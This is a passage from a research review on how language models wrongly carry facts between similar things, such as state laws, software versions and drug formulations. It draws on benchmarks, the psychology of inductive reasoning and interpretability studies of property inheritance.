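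This is the best evidence that the majority rule can be the source of wrong answers, but it is indirect, because lower accuracy on minority rules doesn't by itself show that the wrong answers followed the majority rule. Dozens of states share a majority rule, which makes it a different kind of source from those in Feng's study, such as New York's income limit, which belongs to one state. If a chatbot gives the majority rule to a lawyer in a minority-rule state, the lawyer can't tell which state it came from, and it may not have come from any particular one.

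### Matching rules to countries

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, tested 17 models on the law of China, California and Germany, using the same facts for all three. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the legal representative's consent, beforehand or afterwards.

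When a question named one jurisdiction, the best models almost always chose the right answer, even though the wrong options included rules from the other two. GPT-5.6 scored 99.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 100% and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3%. When the models had to match all three jurisdictions to conclusions from a list, GPT-5.6 fell to 43.7% and Gemini to 40.5%, while Claude scored 86.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise plausible legal conclusions without being able to match each one to the right legal system.

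The first reason to doubt that these results measure confusion between countries is how the researchers chose the questions. Before a question entered the benchmark, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all had to agree on its answer and on the law behind it. This removes many of the questions that confuse models, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how often leading models apply one country's rules to another in ordinary use. This filtering also makes the matching scores surprising, because GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of a set of questions that their predecessors had passed.

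The second reason is the pattern of GPT's errors. In the matching questions, it got China right 47.6% of the time, California 46.6%, Germany 50.7%, and all three 43.7%. If every question covers all three jurisdictions, at most 13.8% of its answers were partly right (the sum of the gaps, 3.9, 2.9 and 7.0 points), and at least 42.5% were entirely wrong. Swapping two jurisdictions' rules would have left the third one right, so most of these failures aren't simple swaps. A problem with the answer format seems at least as likely.

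Claude's errors look more like legal mistakes. By the same arithmetic, it got only one jurisdiction wrong in at least two thirds of the questions it failed. It could have given China the German conclusion while getting Germany right, or picked another wrong option from the list.

### Legal errors that only look like transfer

Saudi Arabia's data protection law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover similar subjects, but models know the GDPR far better. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of each law governs a given matter. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law, whether the question was in English or Arabic.

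The models' wrong article numbers for the Saudi law do not seem to come from the GDPR. Alrajeh asked about rights that only the GDPR contains, such as the right to move one's data to another company (Article 20), and in 15 responses the models never gave the GDPR's article number. When they cited the wrong Saudi article for a matter that the Saudi law does cover, 40% of the wrong numbers were within three of the right one. They also overused Article 13, on the duty to inform people, and Article 7, on consent.

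The GDPR may still have some influence. Its Articles 7 and 13 also cover consent and the duty to inform, so the two overused articles happen to have the same numbers in both laws. A model that cites any Saudi article for the right to move one's data has also given the Saudi law a right that only the European law has. But the question assumes that the right exists, so the model may simply be following the user's premise.

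A similar mix-up can happen within one country. Saudi regulations that implement the data protection law set a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, but the law itself doesn't. When asked which article of the law sets deadlines of this kind, models named an article in six of nine responses. Afane and colleagues found the same sort of error in a research tool sold by Westlaw, a legal publisher. When asked about recovering overpaid food benefits, the tool wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states. In some cases it had applied a rule that lets the state deduct child support from unemployment pay to food benefits. Both provisions belong to the same state's law, so checking that the state is right wouldn't catch the error.

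Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a Stanford tool that searches state statutes. It produced 181 apparent false positives, in which it reported a law that the Labor Department's tables didn't list. When the researchers checked the statutes, they found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases and the government lawyers had missed the provision. Another 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired rules that remain in the statute book, such as a Michigan formula for benefits before October 2000. STARA cited another state's law in only two cases. This is reassuring for tools that work from the statutes, but it is little evidence of how often a chatbot answering from memory would confuse states.

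Some answers apply the wrong country's law because the user never named a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about 60 topics such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without saying where the user lived. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts described US rules and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts described China's. An answer describing China's rules would mislead a Chinese speaker in Germany just as badly as one that attributed those rules to Germany, but the model's error is a wrong guess about which country the user means.

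An answer can also omit the jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot telling a tenant that they generally have 30 days to file a housing claim after a landlord fails to make repairs. Some state may well have a 30-day deadline, but because the answer names no state, nobody can tell whether the model took the rule from another state or made it up.

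### Software versions

Software libraries are collections of ready-made functions, which their developers regularly rename, remove or change. Successive versions are closely related, with most functions unchanged. The table compares two versions of pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data.

| Task | pandas 1.5 | pandas 2.0 | Can the code be carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join two tables with `pd.concat([a, b])` | Works | Works | Yes |
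| Join two tables with `a.append(b)` | Works, with a warning | Fails | Not from 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Count how often each value occurs in the column `colour` and turn the result into a table | The counts are in a column called `colour` | The counts are in a column called `count` | No, in either direction |

The difference in the second row is less dangerous than the one in the third, because the program stops with an error message and the programmer can fix it. In the third row, code that reads the column `colour` runs in both versions, but it gets the counts in 1.5 and the names of the colours in 2.0.

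A model can produce the wrong version's code even if it has seen both versions. Its training text contains programs written for many releases, and a program usually doesn't state which release it needs, because programmers list that in a separate file. So the model can learn that `a.append(b)` is a normal way to combine pandas tables without learning that pandas 2.0 removed it. When a user asks for pandas 2.0 code, the version number has to lower the probability of a call that fits everything else in the prompt. If the model only weakly associates "2.0" with the removal, it will probably write the familiar call. The opposite error can also happen, when somebody who maintains an old system gets code that works only in newer releases.

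*GitChameleon* (2024) tests whether models confuse versions of a software library, using 116 Python problems that each require a particular version. NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, appears in eight versions. The problems use real changes between releases. The researchers chose versions that the models had seen in training, so unfamiliarity with a release can't explain a failure.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) gives the model a problem, some starter code and the required versions, then checks its program with hidden tests. In one setting the model also sees the results of a few visible tests and can revise its code. This feedback should help with `a.append(b)`, which produces an error message, but it will help with the `colour` column only if a visible test checks the values.

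Running the code is a much stricter check than comparing it with a reference answer, but a failed test alone isn't evidence of transfer. The program might call a function from the wrong version, or it might contain an ordinary bug that would fail in every version. Researchers could tell these apart by also running each failed program under the neighbouring versions. If it passes under one of them, the model has written correct code for the wrong version. This would be like looking up which state has a limit of 405%, but more reliable, because a whole program is much less likely than a number to be right for another version by accident.

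### Phones, cameras and product listings

Consumer products have no test suite that rejects a wrong answer. A close substitute is product matching, in which a program decides whether two shops' listings describe the same item. The difficult pairs are variants of one product, such as a phone sold with 128 or 256 gigabytes of storage, whose listings may differ by only one number. If the program merges them, the shop's catalogue can show the smaller phone's price with the larger phone's storage.

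But a chatbot that scores well on product matching may still confuse the two phones. In a matching test, both listings are in the prompt and the model only has to detect that 128 and 256 are different. A customer who asks how long the larger phone's battery lasts gives the model one name and no listing. The answer then depends on whether the model has learned that version's battery life, and even a model that can distinguish the two names may have learned only one figure for both.

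## How do people decide which properties carry over?

A shopper who has read about only the smaller phone also has to guess whether the larger one's battery lasts as long. Psychologists have studied guesses like this since the 1970s, usually by asking about animals, because most people know roughly which animals are related. They give participants an argument with a premise ("Robins have sesamoid bones") and a conclusion ("Sparrows have sesamoid bones") and ask how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. They often choose unfamiliar properties so that participants can't answer from memory.

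### Similar and typical animals

*Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) traces this research to an experiment that Lance Rips published in 1975. Participants imagined a small island where every member of one species had a new contagious disease, then estimated what proportion of other species would have it too. Their estimates were higher when the two species were similar, so they thought a rabbit disease was more likely to affect dogs than bears. Their estimates were also higher when the infected species was typical of its group. Blue jays are more typical birds than geese, and participants expected more infection among other birds when blue jays had the disease than when geese did.

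Whether the second species was typical made no difference. Heit knew of no study before 2000 that had found an effect of the second species' typicality, although *Category-based Induction* (Hampton, 2004) later reported one. Because typicality matters mostly for the animal already known to have the property, people extend a property from robins to geese more readily than from geese to robins.

### Similarity and coverage

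In 1990 Osherson, Smith and colleagues combined similarity and typicality in one formula, the similarity-coverage model. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* counts it among the most influential accounts of how people make these judgements. For an argument with one premise,

strength = α × sim(P, C) + (1 − α) × cov(P, G).

P is the premise category (robins), C is the conclusion category (sparrows), and sim is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. G is the smallest category that contains both (birds), and cov, or coverage, is the average similarity between P and the members of G. The weight α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much direct similarity counts relative to coverage.

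Suppose the only birds are robins, sparrows, geese and penguins, and the only other animals are dogs, mice, cows and whales. The similarities are made up.

| | Robins | Sparrows | Geese | Penguins | Dogs | Mice | Cows | Whales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to robins | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For the argument from robins to sparrows, coverage is the average similarity of the four birds to robins, (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.7. With α = 0.5, the strength is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. For the argument from robins to whales, the smallest category that contains both is animals, and coverage falls to 3.6 / 8 = 0.45. The strength is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.28.

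Coverage produces the typicality effect. With similarity and coverage weighted equally, an inference from robins to penguins has a strength of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50. In the other direction the similarity is still 0.3, but coverage is lower because penguins are unlike most birds. If their similarities to robins, sparrows, geese and themselves are 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, their coverage is the average, about 0.53, and the strength is about 0.41.

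When there are several premises, the formula uses each animal's similarity to the closest premise animal. Robins and penguins together cover the four birds better (0.88) than robins and sparrows do (about 0.73), which fits the finding that varied evidence usually convinces people more. But an extra premise can weaken an argument. Participants thought "flies have it, so bees have it" was stronger than "flies and orangutans have it, so bees have it." Adding orangutans changes the smallest shared category from insects to animals, and flies and orangutans together cover animals poorly.

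### Overlapping features

Steven Sloman's account, published in full in 1993, doesn't need categories such as "bird" to connect robins with sparrows. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, describe it as a small network that works in two steps. It first links each feature of the premise animal to the new property. Then it takes the features of the conclusion animal and measures how strongly they activate the property through those links. With one premise, the result is

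strength = F(P) · F(C) / |F(C)|²,

where F(P) and F(C) are lists of numbers that record which features each animal has. If every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the top line counts the shared features and the bottom line counts the features of the conclusion animal. The strength is then the share of the conclusion animal's features that the premise animal also has.

Suppose a person knows these features:

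- Robins are warm-blooded, breathe air, have feathers, lay eggs, fly, are small and have a red breast.
- Sparrows have the same first six features, plus brown streaks.
- Whales are warm-blooded, breathe air, produce milk, live in the sea, are huge, and have flippers, blubber and a tail fluke.

Robins share six of the sparrow's seven features, so the argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of 6/7, or about 0.86. They share only two of the whale's eight, so the argument from robins to whales has a strength of 0.25. The feature account therefore ranks the two arguments in the same order as the similarity-coverage formula.

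However, the two accounts explain the effect of order differently. In Sloman's formula, swapping the animals changes only the denominator, which depends on the number of features the conclusion animal has, so the argument is stronger when people know less about that animal. Sloman and Wisniewski give the example that people often find "tigers, therefore buffaloes" stronger than the reverse because they know more about tigers.

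This matters for wrong transfer because people usually know a lot about one sibling and little about the other. Suppose someone knows only three features of an obscure drug, and a famous related drug has all three. The formula gives a strength of 1, the maximum, for carrying any new property from the famous drug to the obscure one. The obscure drug's distinguishing features have no effect because the person doesn't know them.

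Cosine similarity can't capture this effect because it is the same in both directions, about 0.27 for robins and whales. The feature formula gives 0.25 from robins to whales and 0.29 from whales to robins.

Sloman and Wisniewski report correlations of 0.96, 0.97, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.77 between the formula's predictions and people's ratings in five sets of data about mammals. The researchers had first adjusted one cut-off for ignoring weak features. The formula also accounted for 11 of 12 known patterns in people's judgements. It did not account for cases where an extra premise weakens an argument, because in the basic version extra premises can only add links.

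### When knowing the category isn't enough

A property of all animals must also belong to all mammals and all reptiles. But in experiments Sloman published in 1998, people rated the argument from animals to mammals as stronger than the one from animals to reptiles. They also preferred the argument from birds to sparrows over the one from animals to sparrows, although both are valid. According to Heit, the reptile argument seems weaker because people's idea of an animal is less similar to a reptile than to a mammal. By the same reasoning, a property of all birds should seem more certain for robins than for penguins, even to people who know that both are birds.

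Osherson and colleagues had found a related error. People judged the argument "robins secrete uric acid crystals, so all birds do" stronger than "robins secrete uric acid crystals, so ostriches do". This can't be right, because if all birds secrete them, ostriches do too.

Participants in Sloman's experiments made the mistake much less often when reminded that all sparrows are animals. They presumably knew this already but hadn't used it.

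In everyday life, some reluctance to assume that penguins share the properties of birds makes sense. "Birds fly" is true as a generalisation, and people who don't apply it to penguins avoid an error. Participants in Sloman's experiments made a mistake because they treated a property of every member of a category as if only most members had it.

### Category labels and appearances

Two animals can be similar because they look alike or because they belong to the same kind. *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) compared the influence of the two using sets of three pictures. In one set, a blackbird looked more like a bat than like a flamingo. Twenty undergraduates read that the flamingo's heart had only a right aortic arch and the bat's only a left one, then had to say which the blackbird had. Across 20 sets, they based their answers on the shared category 86%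 of the time.

Four-year-olds did much the same with simpler facts. They learned that a tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that a dolphin comes up for air, then saw a shark that the experimenter called a "fish". They chose the property of the animal with the same label 68% of the time, compared with 53% for children who answered without seeing the other two animals. When label and appearance agreed, children got 88% right, so appearance still had some influence, as it did for the adults.

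The children weren't simply matching words. They followed the category 63% of the time when the two members had different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". When they chose which colour of dot to put on a picture, a decision unrelated to categories, they followed the label 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

Psychologists disagree about how early children start to reason from categories. Sloutsky et al. (2015) found that only adults did so without a cue directing their attention to the category. Sutherland (2017) argues, against a similarity-based account, that even young children use categories. The result for adults is less controversial, and it suggests that people can infer shared properties from a shared name even when things look quite different.

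### Different properties, different similarities

A measure that gives each pair of animals one fixed similarity can't explain all of people's inferences, even if it includes categories, because the property also matters. In *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, Heit and Rubinstein (1994) found that people extended anatomical properties, such as having a liver with two chambers, to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers. People extended behavioural properties, such as preferring to feed at night, more readily from tigers, which hunt as hawks do.

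Other studies found the same flexibility outside biology. Ross and Murphy asked about foods, which people can group by what they are (bagels with other breads) or by when they eat them (bagels with other breakfast foods). People used the first grouping to infer a food's biochemical properties and the second to infer how it is used.

Sometimes an argument from a less similar animal is stronger. People found "poodles can bite through barbed wire, so German shepherds can" more convincing than the same argument from Dobermans, which are much more like German shepherds. They may reason that if a poodle can do it, any stronger dog should be able to. Heit notes another possible explanation, that people already believe some big dogs can bite through wire, so the poodle adds more varied evidence.

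Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, built these differences into a theory. They use one rule of inference for every property but give it different background knowledge depending on the kind of property. They describe four versions:

| Background knowledge | Kind of property it suits |
|---|---|
| A family tree of categories | Anatomy |
| A map | Things that nearby places tend to share |
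| A threshold on a scale such as strength | Biting through wire |
| A network of causes | Diseases that pass from prey to predator |

The rule is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each set of things that might have the property, then rules out the sets that conflict with the evidence. The probabilities below are invented to show how this could produce the result for hawks.

| Animals that have the property | Probability if it is anatomical | Probability if it is about hunting habits |
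|---|---|---|
| Chickens and hawks | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tigers and hawks | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chickens only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tigers only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hawks only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose people learn that chickens have an anatomical property. The sets that include chickens have a total probability of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, and those that also include hawks have a total of 0.5. The probability that hawks have the property is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If people learn instead that tigers have it, the probability for hawks is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. For a hunting habit, the same rule gives hawks a probability of 0.25 if chickens have the habit and about 0.83 if tigers do.

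The hard part is choosing the right background knowledge. Kemp and Tenenbaum object that psychologists who explain reasoning by intuitive theories rarely specify what those theories contain. Their own framework specifies them, but somebody still has to decide which structure suits a new property. A person who treats a tablet's dosing interval as part of the drug's chemistry will carry it over to the wrong formulation, even if they reason well from there.

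### How people avoid wrong transfers

People rely partly on what they know about which properties vary within a category. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, people imagined visiting an island and meeting one obese member of a tribe called the Barratos. They were unwilling to conclude that most Barratos were obese, but much more willing to generalise from one member's skin colour. They generalised most confidently about an invented substance, floridium, expecting nearly all of it to conduct electricity if one sample did.

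People can hold beliefs of this kind without knowing the values. Someone may be sure that all samples of a metal conduct electricity equally well without knowing whether they conduct it at all. The equivalent for Medicaid would be knowing that income limits vary by state without knowing any state's limit. That would be a reason not to use New York's limit for New Mexico, though it wouldn't supply the right number.

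Four-year-olds can pick up such a belief from two examples. Waxman and colleagues taught children that one breed of dog finds birds and another pulls sleds, then told them that a third breed helps look after sheep. These children mostly applied the new fact only to the third breed. Without the first two examples, children also extended a fact about one breed to other dogs.

Sloman found that people are also readier to extend a property when it has the same explanation in both cases. "Many ex-convicts are hired as bodyguards, so many war veterans are" seems strong because both groups are experienced fighters. "Many ex-convicts are unemployed, so many war veterans are" seems weaker because the two groups may be out of work for different reasons. By the same reasoning, people would extend the effects of a drug's molecule, such as blocking an enzyme, to every formulation, but not the effects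 of a slow-release coating.

But having an explanation doesn't stop people from relying on similarity. Sloman and Wisniewski asked 48 students about familiar properties, some easy to explain (collies suffering heat stroke) and some not (collies hating salted peanuts). Similarity predicted the students' judgements about equally well for both kinds, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 after allowing for how likely the conclusion already seemed. Most students also managed to explain 8 of the 32 arguments that the researchers had expected to be inexplicable, and explanations invented this easily offer limited protection against relying on similarity.

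### Where people go wrong

Gelman and Markman repeated their picture test with properties that depend on an object's size, shape or texture, such as weight. A large pearl weighs more than a small one, even though both are pearls. Four-year-olds chose by category 49% of the time, no better than chance, but individual children differed. Four of the 20 consistently chose by appearance, which was sensible here. Another four consistently chose by label, so they had learned that categories matter but not for which properties. The other twelve showed no consistent pattern.

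Expertise changes the mistakes people are likely to make. Medin and colleagues asked tree experts which trees were likely to share biological properties, such as diseases. Some pairs of trees were close relatives, and others only had the same use, such as giving shade. Taxonomists thought the relatives were more likely to share these properties. Maintenance workers seemed to favour trees with the same use, a grouping that is useful in their work but a poor guide to which trees get the same disease.

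People may be most likely to carry over a property wrongly between close siblings. Coley and colleagues asked American students and Itzaj Maya in Guatemala, who know far more about local wildlife, how far a disease found in one group of animals or plants would extend to a broader group. Both groups of people made strong inferences up to the level of the species and much weaker ones beyond it. The students seem to have had a general belief that members of a species share their biology, even without the facts to support it. If people think of a generic drug name in the same way, they will probably expect all formulations sold under that name to share everything, including the dose.

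These experiments measure how willing people are to extend a property. They mostly can't count wrong transfers, because a question about an invented disease on an invented island has no correct answer. The clear errors are logical ones, such as those Sloman found.

### What to test in a language model

Researchers have since given language models arguments of this kind. The human results suggest four comparisons, which could also use real drugs, products or laws.

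| What influences people | Test | Result that would match people's |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Compare transfers from close and distant relatives | More transfers from close ones |
| Typicality | Ask about each pair in both directions | More transfers from the typical member to the unusual one |
| Category label | Change the label and keep the description the same | Transfers follow the label |
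| Kind of property | Ask the same pairs about different properties | The best source of a property depends on what it is |

Tests of typicality need care because typical things also tend to appear more often in text. If a model gave a rarer painkiller the properties of ibuprofen, the cause could be ibuprofen's typicality, its frequency in text, or how little the model knows about the rarer drug. Penguins can help separate typicality from frequency because they are unusual birds that people write about a great deal. If a model carries properties from penguins to sparrows more readily than from sparrows to penguins, frequency is the more likely cause.

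Invented drug names such as "dimicillin" partly test whether a model relies on labels. They don't show what a model would do if the name's ending conflicted with a description of the drug, as the shark's label conflicted with its appearance.

People's judgments are hardest to match by similarity alone when they depend on the kind of property. Two formulations of venlafaxine are equally similar whether the question is what the drug treats or how often to take it, so a model that relied on one overall similarity would carry over the dosing schedule as readily as the use. Careful people would carry over the use but look for separate evidence about the schedule.

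## Do language models carry properties over as people do?

Researchers usually test whether a language model generalises as people do by telling it a made-up fact, such as "robins are daxable", and asking whether some other animal is daxable too. The invented word keeps the model from answering from memory, as the unfamiliar bones and diseases did for people in the psychologists' experiments.

### Early tests

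Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, taught models a made-up fact by changing their weights, not by stating it in a prompt. They fine-tuned BERT and two similar models to mark sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. Then they trained each model on the made-up fact "a robin can dax" and measured how likely it was to accept the same sentence about other animals. All three models extended the property to other birds more readily than to non-birds, including non-birds with similar representations. They also preferred the right category for six animals, such as dolphins, that share more known properties with another category than with their own. The adults in Gelman and Markman's picture test also followed category over appearance, much as the models did.

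*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) put the facts in the prompt. It gave 22 models the sentence "a wug is a robin" or "a wug is a penguin", followed by "therefore, a wug can fly". A model was right if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after the robin than after the penguin. Average accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second test made the wug a robin and the dax a penguin in the same prompt, and compared the probability that each could fly. Accuracy fell to 59.2% when the penguin came first and to 47.2% when it came between the robin and the conclusion. The largest models lost the most accuracy in the second arrangement, and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored up to 26 points below guessing. Another part of COMPS uses no invented animals and is closer to the problem of siblings. Models easily told which of two very different things had a property, but did up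 to 25 points worse when the two were similar, such as a zebra and a horse.

The distractor result depended heavily on the prompt. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models instructions and up to six worked examples. Accuracy rose from guessing to roughly the level of the models' knowledge of the real animals. But when the researchers asked which of the two invented animals had the property, many models chose an animal by its position in the prompt. Four models fine-tuned to follow instructions did better than guessing on both versions of the test, though one, OLMo-7B, kept favouring the animal mentioned first even when every example pointed to the second.

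Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 110 people on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. The pairs covered 11 of the patterns that Osherson and colleagues had found in people. GPT-4, like people, judged arguments stronger when the animals were similar or the premise animal was typical. But an extra premise can make an argument weaker for people. They are less sure that bees have a property when told that flies and orangutans have it than when told only that flies do. GPT-4 consistently judged the longer argument stronger, often explaining that more examples make a conclusion stronger. Han and colleagues suggest that people assume whoever chose the examples was trying to be helpful, so they take the orangutan as a hint that the property isn't special to insects. GPT-4 may not have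 reasoned about how the examples were chosen.

One of the 11 patterns, that people extend a property more readily from typical things to unusual ones than the reverse, bears directly on wrong transfer. GPT-4 showed no reliable preference for either direction in any of the three groups. However, the people in this experiment showed a clear preference only for birds, so the test may have been too weak to reveal much about the model.

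Han and colleagues also asked for ratings of single arguments, many of them between siblings, such as canaries and storks. GPT-4's ratings of these arguments followed people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage formula did when it used human similarity ratings.

### Penguins and bees

A model that concludes robins are daxable because birds are could be relying on the category or on robins' similarity to most birds. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They tested property inheritance with yes-or-no questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and measured the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

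The question pairs came from 44 everyday categories, such as birds, vehicles and toys. For each category, the researchers took all its members in their dataset and an equal number of non-members, half of them the most similar to the category and half the least similar. This gave 4,032 pairs.

The set has two versions, each based on a different measure of similarity. One measure uses representations of word senses, which reflect the contexts in which words appear. The other uses people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By the odd-one-out measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82). A model that follows the category should answer yes for penguins and no for bees, while a model that follows similarity should be at least as likely to answer yes for bees as for penguins.

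| Model | Correct, word-sense pairs | Correlation with similarity | Correct, odd-one-out pairs | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

"Correct" means the model preferred "yes" for members and "no" for outsiders. Rodriguez and colleagues call this measure taxonomic sensitivity. Guessing would score 0.5.

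But 0.5 is a low baseline, because a model could beat it without using categories at all. Suppose a category has ten members, five similar outsiders and five dissimilar ones, and the model answers yes for everything similar. If all ten members count as similar, it gets only the five similar outsiders wrong and scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75. This is a rough guide, since real members vary in similarity, but it makes 0.79 much less impressive.

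The models' average answers to the difficult pairs are the better evidence that they use categories. The models mostly leaned towards "yes" for members that were not very similar to their category, and seldom did so for similar outsiders. The exception was Llama 3 on the odd-one-out pairs. Greater similarity still raised the probability of "yes" among both members and outsiders. This resembles Sloman's finding that people told something about all birds are more confident that it holds for robins than for penguins.

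The correlations are harder to interpret because they cover members and outsiders together. Members tend to be more similar to their category, and models tend to say yes to members, which accounts for part of each correlation. The odd-one-out measure strengthens this effect because it represents "bird" by the average of the individual birds, which brings every bird closer to the category. The gap between 0.59–0.68 and 0.26–0.42 therefore doesn't show by itself that models rely on the kind of similarity that people see.

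When the question was about a different invented property from the one in the statement, the models correctly preferred "no" 83% to 98% of the time, so they weren't just answering yes to related nouns.

### Searching for the decision inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the model's activations that determines whether the model treats the second thing as a kind of the first. Ordinary activation patching would also copy everything else in an activation, so they used distributed alignment search, which is more selective.

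1. Take two prompts that differ only in their nouns, such as birds and orchids (answer "no") and birds and robins (answer "yes").
2. Pick one layer and one token, and run the model on both prompts to get two activations.
3. Rotate both activations, which means describing them along new axes. The information may be spread over many of the numbers in the original list but lie along a few of the new axes.
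4. Replace the orchid prompt's values along some of the new axes with the robin prompt's values. Leave the rest alone, rotate back and let the model finish.
5. Check whether the answer has changed to "yes".

A computer adjusts the rotation and the choice of axes so that the swap gives the expected answer as often as possible on 3,000 training examples. The researchers then test the swap on other examples and repeat the search at different layers and tokens. The score is the share of swaps that produce the answer that would be correct if the swap carried over only the "is a kind of" relation.

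A small example shows why the rotation matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model stores the category decision in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. The orchid activation is (1, 3) and the robin activation is (5, 1). Swapping in the robin's sum of 6 while keeping the orchid's difference of −2 gives (2, 4). Copying either of the robin's numbers directly would have changed both the sum and the difference.

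A method with this much freedom can find patterns that the model doesn't use. As a check, the researchers repeated the search with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and the scores were always lower. The swap worked best at the last token of the second noun, at around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. It also worked at the end of the prompt in later layers. Changing the first noun's activations had little effect. Mo and colleagues found a similar path for drug names, from the end of the name to the end of the prompt.

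The most informative test used only pairs for which category and similarity predict different answers, namely dissimilar members of a category and similar non-members. Before this test, the researchers trained the swap on the full mixture of pairs, where only category reliably predicts the right answer.

| Model | Word-sense: all pairs | Word-sense: conflicting pairs | Odd-one-out: all pairs | Odd-one-out: conflicting pairs |
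|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The swap worked less well for penguins and bees than for robins and chairs. If the model stored category membership separately from similarity, the search should have found the category part, and the swap should have worked equally well for both groups. The axes that best carry the category decision therefore seem to carry similarity too, which is what Rodriguez and colleagues mean when they call the two entangled. Category still has the larger influence, because a swap that carried only similarity would get nearly all the conflicting pairs wrong, and the lowest score is 0.63.

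In a related experiment, they trained the swap only on similar members and dissimilar outsiders, so that either kind of information would work. Its scores fell substantially on the conflicting pairs in every model, because the search had used similarity.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the word "entangled". First, the scores for all pairs are close to the models' ordinary accuracy, which suggests that the swap carries over the model's own judgement, including its mistakes. Some of the drop may therefore occur only because models judge penguins and bees less accurately. Second, the swap leaves the rest of the activations in place, and similarity information there could still affect the answer. The drop is only 0.03 to 0.05 on the word-sense pairs, so the case for entanglement depends mostly on the odd-one-out measure.

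If the finding holds, an intervention that corrects wrong transfers by making a model less likely to treat similar things alike might also make it worse at recognising what belongs to a category. The model would then lose useful inferences along with harmful ones.

### From members back to categories

Inheritance only runs from a category to its members. If all birds are daxable, robins are too, but robins being daxable doesn't mean all birds are. Rodriguez and colleagues also swapped the nouns in the taxonomically related pairs and counted how often a model's answer changed from "yes" to "no".

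The larger Gemma did so for 49% of the pairs, Llama 3 for 38%, Mistral for 37% and the smaller Gemma for 24%. Changing the prompt's wording raised the smaller Gemma's figure to 55%. In many cases the models seem to have responded to the two nouns being related, regardless of which was broader.

This part of the study is probably the closest to wrong transfer. A property can pass between siblings in two steps, up from one member to the category and then down to another member. A model that accepts both steps will give the 500 mg tablet's dosing rules to the whole brand and then to the 325 mg tablet. The downward step is correct if the rule covers the whole brand, so the error to prevent is in the upward step. However, the study didn't test the two steps together, and a "yes" to the upward question may only mean "probably".

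### All bears, bears and some bears

How far a property should spread also depends on the statement's wording. "All bears are daxable" covers every bear, and "some bears are daxable" covers at least a few. "Bears are daxable" is a generic statement, which describes a kind of thing but allows exceptions. Most writing about products and drugs is generic too. If a manual says that a company's cameras record in 4K, the reader can't tell from the sentence whether the cheapest one does.

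In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) used a 2002 experiment by Susan Gelman and colleagues to test models that process both pictures and text. In the original experiment, children and adults were most willing to extend a property to a newly shown bear when told that all bears have it, less willing when told that bears have it, and least willing when told that some bears have it.

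The children and the models first had to pass tests of basic understanding. They had to recognise the object in a picture and answer questions such as whether all the blocks on a table were blue. Several models answered "no" even when every block was blue. Of the ten models, only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL answered questions about "all" and "some" nearly perfectly.

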